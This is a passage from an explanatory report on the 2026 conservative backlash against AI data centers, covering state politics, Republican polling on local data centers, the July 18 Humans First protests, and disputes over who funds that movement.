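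DeSantis's party then gave him only part of what he wanted. The Florida House let the AI Bill of Rights die because its speaker thought the federal government should handle AI. Both chambers supported making data centers pay their own utility costs and letting local governments keep authority over very large power users. But on the last day of the session, senators removed a ban on nondisclosure agreements between developers and public agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026). The ban would have directly addressed the secrecy that opponents complain about. DeSantis signed the data center law on May 7, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026).

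Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Bloomberg Government that DeSantis wanted to make it "nearly impossible to build a data center in Florida". An energy lawyer said utility executives were puzzled that a pro-business governor would want this. Joshua Gellers, a political scientist in Florida, suggested that DeSantis, who ran against Trump for the 2024 nomination, might be distancing himself from Trump for a future campaign. Gellers added that the position was also popular.

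### Marjorie Taylor Greene

Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the budget bill. In June 2025 she admitted that she had not known about the ban on state AI laws on pages 278 and 279, and said she would have voted no had she known, according to NewsNation's *Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene says she’ll oppose Trump’s budget bill over AI*. When the Senate removed the ban, she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

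She was also the quickest of the four to turn against the data center policy. The day after Trump signed the July order, she attacked it by name over water and the lack of guardrails, according to E&E News' *Marjorie Taylor Greene blasts Trump over AI environmental impacts*. She answered the main argument for the order by saying, "Competing with China does not mean become like China by threatening state rights", according to The Independent.

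In a post reproduced in AlterNet's *'Absolute threat'*, Greene predicted that counties would compete for data centers to eliminate property taxes, and that the buildings would take water from homes and neighboring counties. This prediction is hard to reconcile with her defense of local power. If one county's data center drains the next county's wells, letting each county decide does not protect its neighbors, and a higher level of government has to intervene. Greene did not resolve this problem. By July 2026 she was supporting Humans First, according to The New Republic.

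### Steve Bannon

Bannon objected to the people around Trump before he objected to any policy. Three days before the January 2025 inauguration, he learned that the ceremony would move indoors because of the cold. He guessed that this was to spare the technology billionaires, "the oligarchs", who he thought were too delicate for the weather, as Inskeep (2025) recounts in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*.

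Steve Bannon held no office, but he hosted the show *War Room*. During the Senate's budget fight, Mike Davis, a lawyer for Trump who runs a conservative legal group, phoned Bannon at eight in the morning and asked for the show's first hour to campaign against the ban on state AI laws. The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports that Bannon considered this a huge request. The show usually pressed Republicans to vote for Trump's agenda, but Davis wanted it to urge them to remove part of Trump's main bill. The campaign's effect is unclear, since nobody knows how many senators heard from Bannon's listeners, and many Republican governors already opposed the ban.

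In December 2025 Bannon called Trump's alliance with the industry "crony capitalism" and warned that it threatened the jobs of much of the MAGA base, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*. He told Axios that the populist left and right were united against "the broligarchs", who he predicted would desert Trump when the midterm elections got difficult, according to Raw Story's *Trump confidant warns him 'detested' allies are luring him into midterm 'trap'*. He signed Humans First's May 2026 letter to Trump. NDTV reported that he has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", a concern that quieter data centers with their own power plants would do little to address.

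### Reasons that lead to different policies

The four agree about the companies, but their reasons differ in how easily the White House could satisfy them.

Rising electricity bills were the easiest complaint for Trump to address, because he could make the companies pay without building fewer data centers. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, admitted in December 2025 that in the rural areas where data centers were going up, "everyone's already angry because their electricity prices have risen a lot", according to AlterNet's *MAGA Republicans fume as Trump 'gives away the farm to Big Tech'*. Most rural voters had backed Trump, whose share of the rural vote rose from 59% in 2016 to 69% in 2024, according to Pew Research.

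Local control is harder for the administration to concede because it can stop construction. Tom Leek, the Republican state senator who sponsored Florida's AI Bill of Rights, made a modest case for it. He thought a national standard could work for some aspects of how data centers operate, but that states needed a significant voice in where they are built. The administration accepted part of this argument in its exemption for data center laws, but it was not willing to give up on faster permits.

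The concern for children is almost entirely about chatbots. Hawley and DeSantis both speak about parents whose sons killed themselves after long conversations with them. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for Hawley's GUARD Act, which would allow the prosecution of companies whose products made sexual advances to minors or encouraged them to hurt themselves. Hawley complained in June that the companies were pressing the Senate not to vote on the bill. It could become law without affecting any data centers, but it matters politically to this dispute because parents who distrust a chatbot company are unlikely to trust the same industry's promises about well water.

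Religious objections to transhumanism are the hardest to resolve through compromise. Senator Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" and that people are "creatures—not gods", according to his office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). *The right’s looming war over AI*, in the Christian magazine WORLD, reports that many speakers denounced transhumanism, and The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) lists the attack on the "techno right" first. Someone who believes that building AI is an attempt to replace what God made would not accept it in exchange for lower electricity rates. Hawley does not reject AI entirely. He calls it a tool that people can use for good or ill, and most of his bills would regulate it.

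Resentment of the companies that removed Trump and other conservatives from their platforms also contributed to the break. DeSantis listed "online censorship of political speech" first among the things states would be unable to prevent under a federal ban. Florida already had a law that fines companies for removing political candidates, and a ban might have made such laws harder to enforce. But the White House used the same resentment to argue for preemption. In the December order, Trump accused states of forcing "ideological bias" into AI models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. A conservative who fears censorship can reasonably want Florida's law protected and Colorado's struck down, but this preference depends on what the laws do and has little to do with states' rights. Dan Schneider of MRC Free Speech America, a group that campaigns against censorship of conservatives,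 thought both sides had valid arguments.

### The other "America First" program

Humans First uses "America First" to mean restraining AI companies, while the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, uses it to mean building more computing and energy capacity. Its *America First AI Agenda* (2025), published five months before the Humans First rebrand, starts from the claim that training and running advanced AI takes exponentially more computing power and energy. The institute argues that if regulation keeps the United States from supplying them, China could take the lead, and Americans might come to depend on the Chinese Communist Party for systems their economy and military need. It also cites an estimate that AI investment added more than a percentage point to American economic growth in the first half of 2025.

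The institute blames environmentalists for ruining the American nuclear industry in the 1970s and fears that opponents of AI will repeat the mistake. The comparison with nuclear power deserves an answer from conservatives who want cheap electricity, since unbuilt reactors could have been supplying some of it. But it leaves out the cost overruns that made many utilities give up on reactors.

The institute wants a federal "Gold Permit" to replace all other federal permits for high-priority projects, and a reserve of transformers and gas turbines for emergencies. It also wants states to repeal laws that delay construction. That last proposal conflicts with Humans First, because counties often have no power over a project except to delay it.

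The institute shares many of the dissenters' other concerns. It rejects "blind optimism" about AI as firmly as heavy regulation. It wants chatbots to verify users' ages, accuses Silicon Valley of bias against conservatives and warns that a "transhumanist-led future" could erode human dignity. Like Greene, it argues that "we cannot become China" while trying to beat it, though it was objecting to censorship and mass surveillance rather than to rapid building, as Greene was. Someone can therefore hold nearly all of the religious and cultural objections to AI and still want more data centers, on the grounds that Americans should control the technology.

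### Who pays for the power

By early 2026 nearly everyone in this dispute agreed that data centers should not raise other people's electricity bills. Trump wrote in January that he never wanted Americans to pay more because of data centers, and that technology companies must "pay their own way", as Techstrong IT reported. Hawley presented the GRID Act as a way to make that promise law, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating data center costs bill* (2026). He said he had discussed the issue with Trump and appreciated his position.

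They still disagreed about how much the law should require. The White House promoted a pledge by major technology companies to supply their own electricity, and in March 2026 it urged Congress to encourage the practice. The America First Policy Institute would give faster permits to developers who supply their own power. DeSantis wanted state law to forbid utilities from passing on the costs, and Hawley would require new data centers to stay off the grid.

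The choice matters most when a company abandons a half-finished data center, because the utility's other customers cannot enforce a pledge. The voluntary approach is faster, because a company can open sooner if it can use the grid until its own plant is ready. The White House values that speed highly because it thinks it is in a race. Kremer told AFP that technology companies and their lobbyists had "built a moat around the White House", and she blamed them for the gap between Trump and his voters.

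## What polls show about Republican voters

By the summer of 2026, Trump and his voters did disagree, as Kremer had said, at least about data centers near the voters' homes. In most national polls, half or more of Republicans opposed one in their own area. Their opposition was usually 12 to 20 points lower than Democrats', and they were more evenly divided about building data centers elsewhere in the country.

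### Opposition to a local data center

Gallup first asked about data centers in March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of respondents opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI (48% strongly and 23% somewhat), while only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. *AI data centers Gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026) reports that 63% of Republicans were opposed, compared with 75% of Democrats and 74% of independents. The gap between the parties was wider for strong opposition, at 39% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

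News reports give different dates for this poll, probably because Gallup combined two surveys and published the results on May 13. Gallup asked 1,000 adults the main question between March 2 and 18, then asked 2,054 members of its panel for their reasons in an April web survey.

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,531 adults from June 3 to 8, including 1,463 Republicans. Ipsos (2026) reports that 51% of Republicans would oppose a data center in their community and 21% would support one. Among Democrats, 66% would oppose one and 9% would support one.

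*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, has the best evidence that Republicans changed their minds. It reports two rounds of a survey of about 1,300 adults. Republican opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 39% in February and March to 54% in June and July. A change in who responded cannot explain the rise, because 1,241 people answered both times. Interviewing ended on July 19, the day after the rallies, so the protest can account for little of it.

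| Poll (2026) | Where the data centers would be | Republicans opposed | Democrats opposed | Independents opposed | Neutral answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Your area | 63% | 75% | 74% | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Your area | 39% | 57% | 51% | Yes |
| Ipsos, June | Your community | 51% | 66% | 55% | Yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Your area | 54% | 69% | 53% | Yes |
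| Ipsos, June | The United States | 37% | 54% | 43% | Yes |

The polls in the first two rows cover almost the same weeks but differ by 24 points among Republicans. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer choices. A third of Republicans told Annenberg's interviewers that they neither supported nor opposed local data centers, while Gallup's question listed only degrees of favoring and opposing. Many Republicans may have objected mildly in March and firmly by July.

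POLITICO's polls show less Republican opposition. In July, 33% of Trump's 2024 voters and 53% of Kamala Harris's opposed a data center within three miles of home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Long and Blaeser (2026) wrote in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that attitudes had become more polarized over six months. Annenberg's figures do not support that, because they show the gap between the parties narrowing slightly, from 18 points to 15.

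Opposition kept growing in the autumn, and by October half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles, up from 28% in January, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reports that 57% of 1,045 likely voters surveyed on November 15–17, after the elections, opposed a data center in their community and 35% favored one. POLITICO's October story does not break down its main question by party, and Rasmussen Reports keeps its detailed breakdowns for paying members, so the summer polls remain the better guide to Republican opinion.

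### How the question changes the answer

Republicans are more likely to oppose a data center in their own community than new data centers in general. In the Ipsos poll, 51% of Republicans opposed one in their community, while 37% opposed building new ones in the United States. The gap was nearly as large among Democrats, at 12 points.

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tested the effect of distance more directly by asking the same 2,702 registered voters in April about data centers in three places. Opposition was 53% nationally, 65% in their local area and about 74% on property near their homes. Roughly half of Republicans supported construction nationally, but 53 to 55% opposed it locally, so at least a few must have supported data centers in the country but not in their own area.

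In an Ipsos poll, 43% of Republicans said that a statement calling the rapid building of data centers "mainly a good thing for the country" described their views at least somewhat well. A third of all respondents said the same, including 29% of independents and 26% of Democrats. Most of the Republicans who agreed chose only "somewhat well", although rapid construction is one of the president's priorities.

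The description of a data center can matter even more. Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters in May that data centers power the high-speed internet used for remote work, education and telehealth. 49% then favored one in their community and 40% opposed it. The list of benefits is a likelier explanation for this support than the omission of AI, because Change Research asked its question with and without mentioning AI and found almost no difference at the local level.

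Opposition is also lower when a poll offers a neutral option. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) found that 62% of respondents opposed building more data centers in the country when everyone had to take a side. Two weeks later, Ipsos let people answer "neither"; 32% did, and 44% were opposed.

In a May poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, 49% of voters supported a pause on data center construction and 34% opposed a data center near their home, so at least 15% supported a pause without opposing a data center nearby. Polls on moratoriums are a poor measure of support for Humans First, which opposes a national moratorium. Heatmap found that rural voters were almost 10 points more likely than other voters to support a moratorium. Rural voters lean Republican, but Heatmap's finding does not establish that rural Republicans supported one.

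In the Ipsos poll, 51% of Republicans also said that the statement "governments should not interfere" with private businesses building data centers described their views at least somewhat well. The same share opposed a data center in their own community. Some Republicans must hold both views, which conflict when a county refuses a permit. Humans First wants communities to be able to refuse data centers, so it needs these voters to care more about where they live than about leaving businesses alone.

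### Whether the parties object for the same reasons

Republicans and Democrats largely share the practical worries. In the Ipsos poll, 76% of Republicans, 84% of Democrats and 72% of independents were concerned that AI's demand for power could make electricity more expensive. Mark Thompkins, a Republican in rural Indiana, told Reuters (2026) that his electric bills were "high as it is".

In June, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults to explain their views on data centers in their own words for its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Opponents in both parties most often mentioned water and power, but Democrats used the word "environment" much more often than Republicans did. Some of this may be a difference in vocabulary, since a Republican worried about a well and a Democrat worried about the environment could be thinking of the same aquifer.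 Gallup found that 52% of people who did not worry about the quality of the environment still opposed a local data center.

The parties differ somewhat more over what to do. In a poll reported in August by Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, 18% of Republicans but only 7% of Democrats favored building more power plants. Slowing data center construction had the support of 21% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats. More Republicans (29%) wanted better energy efficiency than favored either of these options.

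Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI itself. The 2026 polls show a modest gap. Ipsos found 71% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats concerned about the growing use of AI, while Annenberg found that 36% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats expected it to have a negative effect on the country. The parties are further apart on regulation, but 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little. That Republican support helps Humans First's case for stricter rules. But Republican voters cared less about protecting state AI laws, as some Republican leaders had fought to do, than about regulation itself. When Annenberg asked in the spring who should take the lead, only 15% of Republicans chose the states, while 47% chose the federal government.

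It is unclear how much dislike of AI drives opposition to data centers. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment in which the university's researchers compared data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. They concluded that people judge the other facilities on their merits but judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry. However, Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months while opinions of AI barely changed, and that frequent AI users opposed them about as much as people who never used AI. Perhaps people can like the technology but distrust the companies.

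Opinions of Trump also affect the answers. In a POLITICO poll, views shifted when the question linked a project to him (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). Part of the gap between the parties may therefore reflect attitudes to the president.

### How many opponents live near a data center

According to a statistic that circulated in June, only 8% of data center opponents "actually live near one" (Bove, 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*). The figure comes from the Milltown Partners poll of 6,872 registered voters, conducted from May 10 to 20. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) instead describes it as the share of opponents who said they knew of a data center near their home. Neither article gives a distance, so respondents may have decided for themselves what "near" meant.

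Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) measured how close people live to data centers instead of asking them. Using a database of locations from February 2026, it calculated that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, or 42% if planned ones are included. People near data centers and people farther away had similar opinions about the centers' effects on energy costs, the environment and jobs. If opponents are spread around the country like everyone else, far more than 8% of them live within five miles of an operating data center, and most of those who do are unaware of it.

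Five miles is a broad definition of living near a data center. A circle with that radius covers almost 80 square miles, and few people at its edge would hear the cooling fans. Most existing data centers are in urban areas, where one more large building may go unnoticed, while 67% of the planned ones are in rural areas. The 8% figure is good evidence that most opponents are not reacting to a data center they know. Their objections can still be reasonable, because people can oppose a project before it is built or pay higher electricity bills because of one far away.

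### Polls by interested groups

A poll by Milltown Partners, which advises leading AI companies, found more people willing to accept a data center near home (38%) than opposed to one (34%). Most other polls from that spring found more opposition than acceptance. Milltown's sample included extra voters from five states with current projects. The firm's client list is a reason for caution, but the same poll found three times as much support for a moratorium as opposition to one, a result AI companies are unlikely to have welcomed.

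Groups on the other side also commission polls. *POLLING MEMO*, by the climate advocacy group Climate Power, found that 52% of voters opposed building data centers where people live. America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, concluded that Americans would be receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar power, which is the policy it wants. Kremer cites a poll that deserves the same caution, because it comes from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Gallup, Ipsos and Annenberg are better sources for what Republicans think.

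Advocates' polls often test arguments. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that support for data centers rose by a net 31 points after voters were told that modern ones recycle water. This helps in writing advertisements, but in a real campaign an opponent would reply, and voters would have days or weeks to forget the claim.

### Whether the issue decides votes

Some Republicans oppose a data center in their community but still support Trump, who promotes data centers. In the Ipsos poll, 79% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance and 51% opposed a data center in their community, so at least 30% did both. Only 3% of Republicans planned to vote for a Democrat for Congress. When asked which everyday expense Congress should put first, 6% chose electricity, far fewer than chose health care or gasoline. One Republican respondent, a retiree in South Bend, Indiana, told Reuters that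 data centers were among his top three issues, but the poll does not show how many people agreed with him.

In October, POLITICO asked more directly about votes. It found that 41% of people would be less likely to back a Republican candidate who favored a local data center, and 39% would be less likely to back a Democrat who did. These answers probably exaggerate the effect, because a lifelong Democrat who would never vote for a Republican can still answer "less likely." The question also makes people aware of a position that many voters would otherwise not have noticed, since 46% did not know where their own House candidate stood.

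Rasmussen Reports wrote in November that opposition to data centers had "a huge impact" on the midterms. But its published result is about a proposed data center in the respondent's community, so it cannot show why anyone voted as they did.

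## What happened at the protests on July 18

Opponents of data centers held the first nationwide protest against them on Saturday, July 18, 2026, at 142 sites in 42 states, by Reuters' count. Published headcounts ranged from about a dozen people to about fifty.

### How 13 rallies became 142

Humans First relied heavily on others to hold these protests. It advertised the day on a website and social media and invited local groups to sign up, according to Transformer. The aim was to bring together local campaigns that had mostly worked alone, Techstrong.it reported.

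The arrangement also helped the local groups, which wanted attention. Renee Spaziani, who helped lead the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, told Spitfire News that many traditional journalists ignored requests for coverage. On July 18 at least four writers came to Kenilworth, roughly one for every ten protesters.

Humans First's list of protests grew from 13 locations in five states on June 18 to rallies in 22 states by July 7, according to Axios Houston (2026). The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* gives a later tally of 120 sites in 37 states. On July 18, KSL's *Data center protests go national as backlash grows*, an early version of the Reuters story, reported at least 125 planned locations. Reuters later raised the number to 142.

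Reuters does not explain where the figure of 142 came from. It probably came from the group's own list of sign-ups, since no reporter could have checked that many places in an afternoon. Such a list may include protests that never happened and omit some that did.

### Where the protests were

Texas had the most protests, with 18, followed by Georgia with 11 and California with eight. Pennsylvania, Florida and Indiana had seven each. The other 36 states had 84 in total, a little over two per state on average. One of those was in Wasilla, Alaska.

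Texas could be expected to have the most protests because it has about 335 operating data centers, another 248 planned and more people than any state except California. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had also moved partway toward the protesters' position, saying about two weeks earlier that "we must prohibit" data centers in rural Texas.

Relative to population, Georgia and Indiana had the most protests of the six states, with about one for every million residents, compared with one for every five million in California. Georgia was the country's fastest-growing data center market, according to figures from the real estate company CBRE cited in DeSmog's *Georgia County Puts Off Key Data Center Vote After Public Backlash*. It is also Kremer's home state, so her contacts there may explain the number of protests just as well as the market's growth.

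Virginia's absence from the six states Reuters lists is harder to explain, because it had more data centers than any other state in a February count and Humans First had planned rallies there from the start. Loudoun County, which has the highest concentration of data centers in the country, had no protest. Steidler, in *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, credits the industry with keeping the county's property taxes low, which may be why some residents put up with it. He writes for the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, and believes Loudoun has room for many more data centers.

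But a week earlier, nearly 200 people had rallied at the Virginia capitol in Richmond, according to Henrico Citizen's *Henricoans among nearly 200 at Capitol Bell Tower rally* (2026). Environmental, consumer and justice groups organized that rally, and they may not have wanted to turn out again so soon, particularly for a group led by an organizer of the January 6 rally.

Protesters in several places opposed a new data center rather than one already running. Most of California's nearly 300 data centers are in Santa Clara and Los Angeles, according to the local news site inewsource (2026), but the state's best-documented protest was far away in the desert of Imperial County, where a developer wanted to build one. This fits Pew's finding that many Americans live within a few miles of an operating data center, since most of them seem not to know it, while public hearings and construction make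 a planned one easier to notice.

### Kenilworth, New Jersey

The fullest accounts of the day come from Kenilworth, a blue-collar borough of about 8,500 people. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company whose customers include OpenAI and Google, was building a $1.8 billion data center complex there with the council's approval. The Union County Residents Alliance Coalition, a local group formed to fight the project, led the protest. Spaziani said she decided to take part after twice seeing an advertisement for the national day on Facebook. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for one, so she may have seen an ordinary post.

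Smoke from Canadian wildfires had made the air unhealthy, and storms were flooding roads. Even so, more than 30 people gathered outside the municipal building according to Transformer, and more than 40 according to Spitfire News. Drivers honked in support. Early in the afternoon, the protesters began marching as the rain got heavier. One of them, Toni, used a wheelchair and an oxygen tank and lived beside the construction. Spaziani said fumes from the site had put her in the hospital for several days.

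Other protesters complained about noise, bills and the way the council had treated them. Alyssa Magnifico, 22, had learned of the project when construction began about 200 feet from her house. Wanda España expected to pay more for water and electricity. According to Spitfire News, local independent reporters had discovered that CoreWeave wrote the mayor's talking points about the data center. The protesters wanted to recall the council members who had approved the project.

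Many of them could not have voted in a recall. Magnifico and España live in Union, a much larger township next door, and the site is on the border. Spaziani complained that council members dismissed the critics as outsiders. España was sure that the project would have lost if officials had "put this to a vote", but a vote held only in Kenilworth would have excluded her. The case is awkward for Humans First, which wants communities to decide for themselves, because Kenilworth's elected council made the decision but many of the people closest to the building live in Union.

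Kenilworth leans Republican in a mostly Democratic state, and the protesters included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. Magnifico and her friends lean left. A New York Post writer in the crowd, who thinks people exaggerate the dangers of AI, said it looked like "mostly lefties". The New Republic's reporter disagreed, though it was hard to tell people's politics from their appearance because they were wearing rain gear.

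The protesters who spoke to Transformer seemed to know little beyond the name of Humans First, which had called the national protest. Spaziani learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand because they feared that Humans First also stood for things they strongly opposed, including white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. Spaziani, who says she belongs to neither the right nor the left, dismissed their concerns. She said she had joined because "we need more eyes on Kenilworth".

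Kremer gave these people a date and some publicity, but most had come to oppose CoreWeave rather than to support her, and would probably have stood beside anyone who opposed the company.

### Imperial County, California

The largest headcount Reuters reported was in Imperial County, on the Mexican border. Ivan DelSol, a left-leaning 54-year-old who helped lead the protest, said about 50 people came in temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit.

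They opposed a $10 billion data center that could become California's largest AI data center. It would draw 330 megawatts, according to TechSpot. Its developer, Sebastian Rucci, had repeatedly promised to cool it with recycled wastewater, and in February a post on his law firm's website said the project "does not touch a single drop of the Colorado River". But in June his company sued the local water utility, the Imperial Irrigation District, for 260 million gallons of river water a year. KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River* (2026) compares this to the yearly needs of about 7,300 county residents.

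That water is a very small share of what the district already receives. Even TechSpot's slightly higher figure of 287 million gallons is only about 0.03% of the district's annual entitlement, and farms use most of the rest. DelSol objected partly to the purpose, calling it "dystopian" to use so much fresh water for AI. Residents also had good reason to distrust Rucci's other promises after he went to court for water he had said he would not need.

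In April the county's supervisors had voted 4 to 1 for a land merger that the project needed. On June 16, two days before Humans First announced its protest, they gave the opponents a win by unanimously pausing all data center projects for at least 45 days, according to inewsource (2026). They also decided to form a 19-member committee to recommend new rules by January 2027. Two supervisors who had wanted more technology companies in the county now said the county needed more information. Rucci said he would also sue over the pause.

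Residents won the pause by attending board meetings for a year to demand an environmental review. No one has reported that Humans First played a part. But the pause would expire at the end of July unless the supervisors extended it, so the protesters could still try to influence that decision.

### Small protests in Republican and swing states

Atlanta's protest drew only about a dozen people. Jake Watts, a volunteer, told Reuters that they had traveled from smaller Georgia towns where companies are building the largest data centers. One of their signs read that Georgia "never voted for hyperscale AI data centers". The protest was one of several similar ones in July, which may have split attendance.

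Georgians had turned out in much larger numbers for meetings with officials. In August 2025, dozens of people packed a county hearing in Newnan, 40 miles southwest of Atlanta, to oppose a $17 billion data center called Project Sail, while others stood outside. In Kenilworth, more than 100 people had argued with the council over CoreWeave, at least twice as many as came on July 18. People with one free evening could reasonably choose a meeting that can change the outcome over a protest.

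In Tyler, a city in conservative East Texas, Eva Cardona, a 31-year-old self-described "political nomad" who had never been an activist before, organized a protest of about a dozen people. She told Reuters that she had been hearing about unregulated AI and its rapid growth, and wanted to do something "more hands-on than just your standard Facebook post". Unlike the people in Kenilworth, she did not mention a building near her home. Of all the reasons given in these reports, hers are the closest to Humans First's wider program.

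In Fredericksburg, Virginia, a young man carried a sign reading "We thrive on water not data." The city is near King George County, whose board voted in 2024 to renegotiate its deal with Amazon.

Steidler went to the protest in Charles Town, West Virginia, after finding none near his home. He saw two people when it began at 10:30 a.m. and 12 to 15 at its height, nearly all of them senior citizens. They were respectful and mostly silent. One briefly chanted "No GOP data centers", and another wore a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate for the state legislature. The only other press he noticed was a German television crew.

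Steidler concludes that there is "no evidence that Humans First is a conservative organization". Seeing two Democrats on a sidewalk is not enough to support that conclusion, and the people running the group had worked for Trump. His observations do suggest that Humans First had not reached many conservatives in Charles Town, although West Virginia is one of the most Republican states in the country. The chant also made sense there because a Republican legislature had stopped West Virginia's counties from enforcing their own rules on data centers.

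Local organizers were also at work in Kentucky, another Republican state (Autry, 2026, *As data centers spring up in Kentucky, local organizers rally citizens*). In Florida, demonstrators gathered outside Peace Hall in New Port Richey, north of Tampa.

Humans First organized the protest mainly for conservatives, but few appear in the reporting. Reuters, Transformer and Spitfire News quoted six protesters by name, and none described themselves as conservative. Six people are too few to represent 142 protests, and reporters may have looked for the unexpected. Transformer did meet Republicans in Kenilworth. Kremer called the anger nonpartisan and told Reuters that people had learned one day that a "monstrosity" was coming to their community and did not want it.

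### How many people came

The total attendance is unknown. Chris Barron, the spokesman for Humans First, said "We were thrilled with the turnout", but he told Reuters that he had no counts for the country or for individual cities. Local organizers said that attendance was lower than they had expected in some rural areas and in big cities such as Atlanta.

| Protest | People | Source of the count |
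|---|---|---|
| Imperial County, California | About 50 | A protest leader, to Reuters |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | More than 30 or more than 40 | Transformer; Spitfire News |
| Atlanta, Georgia | About 12 | A volunteer, to Reuters |
| Tyler, Texas | About 12 | Reuters |
| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12 to 15 | Steidler |

Steidler is a critic, and he may have missed people who came later because he stayed for little more than half an hour. But his count is close to a volunteer's count for Atlanta, and the volunteer had no reason to understate the crowd's size. Techstrong.it also reported that the rallies ranged from a dozen to several dozen people.

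Probably between about 1,700 and 7,100 people took part nationwide, although a few large rallies that no national reporter attended could push the total higher. The low estimate is the total if every protest had been as small as Tyler's, and the high estimate is the total if every protest had been as large as Imperial County's. Bad weather kept some people at home, at least in New Jersey and the California desert. Transformer reported that one critic had claimed, apparently incorrectly, that protesters in a photograph posted by Humans First were AI-generated.

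The number of sites is better evidence of reach. A group that had existed for about six months found people in 42 states willing to choose a place, make signs and put their names to a protest, and did most of this in a month. That would have been very difficult if the anger had existed in only a few counties. But a site needs only one organizer, so a protest of two people counts as much as one of two hundred. The count also doesn't show whether the people who came were conservatives, had heard of Kremer or agreed with her group about moratoriums.

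It also leaves out opponents who stayed away. The country had 833 local groups fighting data centers by the end of March. Even if a different group ran each protest, only about one in six took part. Some may have objected to the organizers, and others may have had a zoning hearing that week.

### The comparison with 2009

Kremer had predicted a revolt on the scale of the Tea Party, and by that standard the turnout was poor. The Tea Party's best-known early protests, on Tax Day, April 15, 2009, took place in several hundred towns and cities. Attendance estimates vary widely but run to hundreds of thousands. Even 7,100, a generous estimate for July 18, would be a small fraction of that.

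It is fairer to compare the July 18 protests with the Tea Party's first coordinated protests, held in about 40 cities on February 27, 2009. Humans First had more than three times as many sites on its first attempt, but attendance figures for the Tea Party protests are too unreliable to say which drew more people. The Tea Party grew enormously in the seven weeks after those protests, so a small first protest does not rule out a large movement.

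The Tea Party's early growth depended on people who wanted to belong to it, but the protesters in Kenilworth already belonged to a local group and needed only publicity from Humans First. To turn them into a national movement, Kremer would have to give them a reason to stay involved after their own data center was approved or defeated. She told Transformer that Humans First would start training local organizers more deliberately in the coming months.

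## The dispute over whether the movement is genuine

Some critics said that Humans First was a front for effective altruists or for the left. Others said that foreign money, perhaps from China, was behind the wider opposition to data centers. These accusations concern different organizations and donors, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

### Schachtel's essay and the people who spread it

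The charge against Humans First reached a large audience in March 2026, during the group's town hall at a Manhattan church. Close to 75 people attended, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay by Jordan Schachtel on X and called the group "a censorship power play". His post got more than 21 million views. Elon Musk shared it early the next morning and called the essay "troubling".

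Schachtel argued that effective altruists could not win over conservatives under their own name, because their donors were Bay Area progressives and the right distrusted their institutions. He thought staff at CAIS had built Humans First to get around this and picked Joe Allen to make it look conservative. He also wrote in The Dossier that the group's Instagram account had once shown almost only staff of organizations aligned with effective altruism. He expects rules about AI "safety" to become limits on what AI systems may say, but he cites no proposal from Humans First that would do this.

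The people spreading the charge had their own interests. In August, Transformer identified Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, though it is unclear whether he already had that job in March. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump White House official, founded this pro-AI group, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. Musk runs an AI company and owns X, whose money Humans First wanted politicians to refuse. Sacks is a technology investor. He made a broader version of the charge in November 2025, before Humans First existed, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025).

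None of this makes Schachtel wrong about who incorporated the group, which other reporting confirms.

The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, said the effective altruism movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years and had hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover", according to the Washington Examiner. The total is a poor measure of spending on AI, because it includes nonprofit grants in general, and effective altruists give heavily to causes such as preventing malaria. The alleged tactic is believable, though, because CAIS did look for a conservative to lead half of Humans First.

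### Action Network and the July report

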